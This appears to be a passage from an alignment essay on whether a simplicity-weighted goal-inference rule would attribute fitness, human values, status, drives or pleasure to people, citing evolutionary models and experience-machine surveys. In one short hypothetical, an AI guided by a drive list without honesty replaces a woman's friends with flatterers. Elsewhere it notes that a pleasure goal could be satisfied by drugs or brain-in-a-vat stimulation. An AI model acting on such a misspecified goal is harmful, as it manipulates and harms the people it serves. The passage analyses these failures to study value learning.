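People who want large families tend to leave more descendants than people who don't. If the wish is partly genetic, it should become more common. Cannell makes the stronger claim that some people already pursue fitness consciously, and that their genes would spread if the other mechanisms behind reproduction failed too often. TekhneMakre also thinks selection would eventually make people more strategic about fitness, and may already be doing so.

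The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, gives a rough idea of the speed. It states that

change per generation = h² × S.

Here h² is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. S is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average among everyone in their generation. When the trait is the number of children itself, S equals the variance divided by the mean. Suppose people have 1.7 children on average, as in the Uppsala study, with a variance of 2. S is then about 1.18. If h² is 10 per cent, the next generation will have about 0.12 more children each, on average.

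The table shows how many generations it would take to reach larger families, if the variance and h² stayed the same.

| h² | To reach 2.1 children | To reach 4 | To reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 164 | 1,214 |
| 10% | 4 | 33 | 243 |
| 20% | 2 | 16 | 121 |

If heritability (h²) is 10 per cent and a generation lasts 30 years, families would average four children in about 1,000 years. But the calculation assumes that nothing else affects family size. Birth rates in many countries have fallen by more than half within two generations, so cultural change could easily outweigh a genetic increase of 0.12.

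Culture can also be inherited. In the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, one commenter expected high-fertility groups to replace the rest. Another thought the differences between such groups were mainly cultural, which leaves them open to outside influence. Suppose a religious community makes up 1 per cent of a population and its women have six children each, but half of the children leave and adopt the majority's average of 1.6. The community would grow to about 9 per cent of the population in four generations, but it would never exceed a third because half of each generation would join the majority.

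Even if selection on genes produced large families, it wouldn't necessarily produce people who cared about fitness. It favours any trait that leads to more surviving children, which might be a love of babies, a dislike of hormones or, as one commenter suggests, a tendency to forget condoms.

The rule could return fitness in all these cases. Suppose one of Marta's distant descendants loves babies and has eight children. A rival can no longer match her by having a large family and neglecting most of it, so her b(fitness) might be 50,000, like the Dogon mother's. If her values still earn 52,000 bits and take 12,000 to describe, fitness wins by 8,000. Her sister wanted only two children but had eight because she kept forgetting her pills. She earns the same 50,000 bits on fitness but fewer on her values, because she has fulfilled them less well, so fitness wins by even more.

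A new technology could expose the mistake again. If a clinic offered the first sister strangers' embryos screened to produce healthy, cheerful babies, she might gladly raise many of them. A fitness maximiser would refuse unless raising them helped her own relatives.

Selection could make fitness the right inference if it favoured people who kept asking how far their genes would spread, in conditions their ancestors had never met. This is most likely if technology keeps changing so fast that every simpler desire soon stops leading to descendants. Cannell doubts that a brain running on 20 watts could do well by calculating fitness directly, and thinks a good design at that power will always rely on a complicated set of substitutes for that calculation. If so, even the descendants of people who survived many such changes would probably want children, status and company for their own sake.

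## Would some other goal score better than both fitness and human values?

Kosoy's rule scores every computable goal and picks the highest, so it could pick some other goal even if human values score higher than fitness. In the invented figures for Marta, the mother of two, fitness scored 36,000 and her values scored 40,000. A third goal that takes 5,000 bits to describe would outscore both if it had more than 45,000 performance bits. Her values have 52,000, so this goal could leave out much of what she cares about, as long as the omissions reduced performance by less than 7,000 bits.

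If Marta prefers tea to coffee, including this in the goal might add about 10 performance bits, but it also adds about 10 bits to the description, so the score doesn't improve. Her wish to keep her children healthy is more likely to improve it, because the wish is fairly short to state but takes a great deal of knowledge and judgement to fulfil. The highest-scoring goal would therefore tend to keep the wishes that are hard to satisfy and drop many of the simpler ones, however much she enjoys satisfying them.

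### Why selection favours goals in between

An animal that understood perfectly how its actions affect its number of descendants would do best by wanting only descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that this is generally false when the animal's understanding is imperfect.

In their model, a woman decides whether to take an option, such as eating some food that is risky to reach. If she takes it, she survives long enough to reproduce with probability p, and if she leaves it, with probability q. She gets a signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, because natural selection can't produce a separate rule for every situation. Reproducing is worth 1 to her, and taking the option is worth y in itself. She takes it if

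y + δ > 0

where δ is her estimate of p minus her estimate of q. If she interprets her signals correctly, the best value of y is zero. Otherwise, selection favours the y that makes her indifferent at the point where taking the option and leaving it are, on average, equally good for her fitness.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she observes it exactly. q is always one third, but her signal about it is random noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. If she cares only about reproducing, she succeeds 50 per cent of the time, because she usually overrates the option of leaving the food. If she also enjoys food for its own sake, with y at its best value of one third, she succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time. If she knew q, she would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so enjoying food makes up nearly half of the success she loses by not knowing q.

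On this theory, the list of basic wants could be fairly short, since people need an innate liking only where their understanding fails. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that nobody needs an innate taste for courtship if they like sex and know what leads to it. But the theory also predicts complications, such as a steak on the table being more tempting than one in the grocer's freezer. They suggest that ancestral hunters were better at judging whether a hunt was worthwhile than whether it was safe to skip a meal, so selection made people more responsive to their own beliefs about hunting than to their beliefs about food in front of them. A program that gave steak one fixed value would be shorter, but it would get some of Marta's choices wrong.

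In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people care about anything besides offspring. They answer that natural selection and the individual have different information. Fatty food reliably helped people's ancestors over many generations, but no one is born knowing this. A hunter knows where today's prey is, which selection couldn't have anticipated. The paper treats selection as a designer who uses the long-term information, s, to choose a person's utility function. The person then acts on that function using local information, t.

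Their main theorem assumes, among other things, that the same changes in conditions make more of every action worthwhile. It states that the following utility function leads to the action with the highest expected fitness, whatever s and t are:

U = y + α(x, s).

Here y is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, x is the action, and α is how much the person likes or dislikes the action itself. They also prove that, apart from special cases, a utility function that depends only on y does worse.

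In their simplest example, s and t are independent estimates of the ideal amount of some activity, and fitness falls with the square of the error. If λ is the precision of s as a share of the total, the best choice is λs + (1 − λ)t. The utility function that produces it is

U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)².

Suppose a woman's ideal food intake is 3,000 calories a day according to ancestral experience, but 2,000 according to her own impression. If the ancestral estimate is three times as precise, λ is 0.75 and she should eat 2,750. She will eat that much if she dislikes departing from 3,000, with a weight of 3 on the squared difference. If the ancestral estimate carried no information, the weight would be zero and she would care only about offspring.

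Rayo and Robson dismiss two other designs as unrealistic. People could be born knowing everything in s, in which case wanting only offspring would work perfectly. Or their utility function could assign 1 to the ideal action in every circumstance and 0 to anything else. That function would be degenerate, and people would be automatons with no reason to draw conclusions from evidence.

The theorem adds another candidate goal, offspring plus a set of drives. In Marta's case, the offspring term probably isn't worth including. It would take up to 2,000 bits to describe, and she stopped at two children when she could have had more, so the drives would still have to explain most of her behaviour. Rayo and Robson say that the mechanism may no longer maximise fitness now that people have contraception.

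### How closely do evolved wants track fitness?

If people's wants tracked fitness closely, a list of those wants would almost be another description of fitness. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, simulated Samuelson and Swinkels's model to test whether wants do track fitness closely. They disputed a view they attribute to the economists, that how much people like an action is unrelated to how much it helps them reproduce.

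Their agents lived on a 41 by 41 grid and chose between two actions, A and not-A. When an action succeeded, the agent copied itself into an empty neighbouring square, with small mutations. Each agent inherited a liking for A, and in the first experiment its estimates of the chances of success stayed fixed. In three sets of 30 runs, the average correlation between an agent's liking for A and its number of offspring was about −0.012, zero and 0.012. Korb and Brumley attribute the negative correlation to agents overrating A and the positive one to agents underrating it. They conclude that the theory allows any relationship between liking and fitness.

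The correlations are tiny, since 0.012 accounts for less than 0.02 per cent of the variation in offspring. Their signs also have a simpler explanation. Even if every agent had predicted perfectly, liking A would have hurt in the runs with a negative correlation, where A was the worse action, and helped in the runs with a positive correlation, where it was the better one.

In a second experiment, the agents' estimates could evolve too. Among agents that began by underrating A, the average liking for it reached 0.84 if likings evolved from the start and estimates only from step 150 of 501. With the order reversed, it reached 0.40. Korb and Brumley think this supports their theory that animals acted on feelings before they could predict, and that a liking for useful actions then persisted. Likings had longer to grow in the first case, but they had just as long when both evolved from the start,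 and the average was then 0.63, so the order seems to matter as well.

An agent that always chooses A behaves the same whether its liking for A is 0.40 or 0.84, so a program describing its goal can use a round number. If human drives work the same way, a short list of drives with rough weights could fit people's behaviour nearly as well as a long list with exact weights.

### Survival, drives and pleasure

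One rival to both fitness and human values is the goal of staying alive with plenty of resources and high status. Describing this goal doesn't require family trees, but it does require definitions of wealth and esteem. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that selection gave people a concept of status and made many of them pursue it remarkably well. A critic replied that a boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and later dream of being a film star, without any single idea connecting the two wishes. The critic may be right about the boy's mind, but goal inference could still attribute both wishes to a desire for status, because it scores how closely people act as if they were maximising a goal.

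This goal gets the bits for survival and everyday competence that fitness and human values also get. But Marta has spent money and lost sleep raising her two children, and may have missed a promotion because of them. A policy of having no children could include wasting some of her income and making worse decisions at work, and still leave her as rich and respected as she is. That lowers b for this goal, just as the chance to have more children lowered her b(fitness). The goal would fit a childless woman with a successful career much better.

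A weighted list of drives can include love of one's children, so it avoids this problem. Rayo and Robson mention a modern list that includes food, prestige, temperature, a view and sex, and Jeremy Bentham's 1789 list of 26 kinds of simple pleasure and pain. If each of Bentham's 26 takes 200 bits to describe and 10 bits to weight, the list takes 5,460 bits and would beat Marta's values if it earned more than 45,460 performance bits. This seems possible, because much of her skill goes into a few things, such as bringing up her children, earning a living and getting on with people. No one has measured how many bits such a list would earn.

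An AI that used the list to help Marta could still do harm. Suppose the list includes company and admiration but not honesty. If her friends are honest, the list might lose few performance bits by leaving out honesty, but the AI could then replace her friends with flatterers.

Pleasure might be shorter to describe than either of these goals. A program could point to Marta's brain and add up some chemical signal of reward. But if drugs can produce a large enough signal, a policy could match her total by obtaining them and staying alive, even if it did most other things badly. Drugs would then reduce b(pleasure) just as sperm banks reduce an ordinary man's b(fitness). A definition that subtracted the misery of addiction would be harder to exploit, but it would take more bits.

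### Happiness with or without reflection

A reader of Kosoy's plan objected that it would choose the wrong kind of happiness. The reader compared U₁, happiness as measured by certain chemical states of the brain, with U₂, the happiness people would endorse if they were much wiser. Putting everyone's brain in a vat and stimulating it would score well on U₁ but not on U₂. The reader thought that U₁ was probably simpler and that the way people behave now serves both about equally well. If so, b(U₁) and b(U₂) are about the same, and U₁ scores higher under the rule because it is simpler.

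Happiness is a stronger competitor to human values than fitness is, because contraception, small families and unused sperm banks count against fitness but hardly count against happiness. Marta takes the pill so that she can have sex, sleep and time to herself without a third child, and she presumably enjoys all of them. Her small family therefore needn't lower b(U₁) at all, although it lowered b(fitness). Even the childless woman who got no performance bits for fitness could get tens of thousands for happiness.

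The objection depends on people serving both kinds of happiness equally well. This is plausible in everyday life, but Marta might refuse the vat. If she did, a policy that accepted it could neglect nearly everything else and still score higher than her on U₁. As with Soares's offers, this matters only if worlds with such an offer get enough weight.

### Do people refuse pure pleasure?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A person connected to it might feel she was writing a great poem or falling in love, and wouldn't remember that a machine was responsible. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 students said they would rather live in reality. In a later study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71 per cent refused a similar offer.

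These refusals seem to show that people want more than pleasure, but some people may have refused for other reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey seemed not to accept the terms of the story, for example because they worried that the machine would break down. People may also prefer the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked 24 students to imagine that they were already connected, only three chose to leave, though in this version their real life was bleak.

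Weijers tried to reduce this bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5 per cent of the 82 people asked thought he should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

Hindriks and Douven found that acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent when they replaced the machine with a pill. The pill made people feel better without changing what they perceived, so someone could take it and still care about living in the real world. This result suggests that many people object more to losing touch with reality than to artificial pleasure.

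Some answers that weaken the philosophers' argument are good evidence of people's goals. Several people refused because of their responsibilities, and one said they couldn't ignore "my husband and son". Philosophers set such answers aside because Nozick's question is about what is good for the person choosing. But goal inference is about what people pursue, and someone who gives up a lifetime of bliss for a husband and son is not pursuing only their own pleasure. *Experience machine experiments* describes a similar argument by Basil Smith, who thinks people may prefer their present life because they want to keep their relationships. If he is right, part of what looks like a bias could be one of their values.

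All of these are answers to questionnaires, mostly from students, and nobody had to give anything up. About one person in six in Weijers's first survey didn't choose reality, so pleasure might describe some people's goals better than others'.

Even reliable refusals would mainly be evidence against the simplest definitions of pleasure. A program could count chemical happiness only while a person is awake, moving around and with other people. That restriction might take a few hundred extra bits, and it would exclude both the vat and the machine. It would fit Marta's refusals but still leave out much of what she would endorse on reflection.
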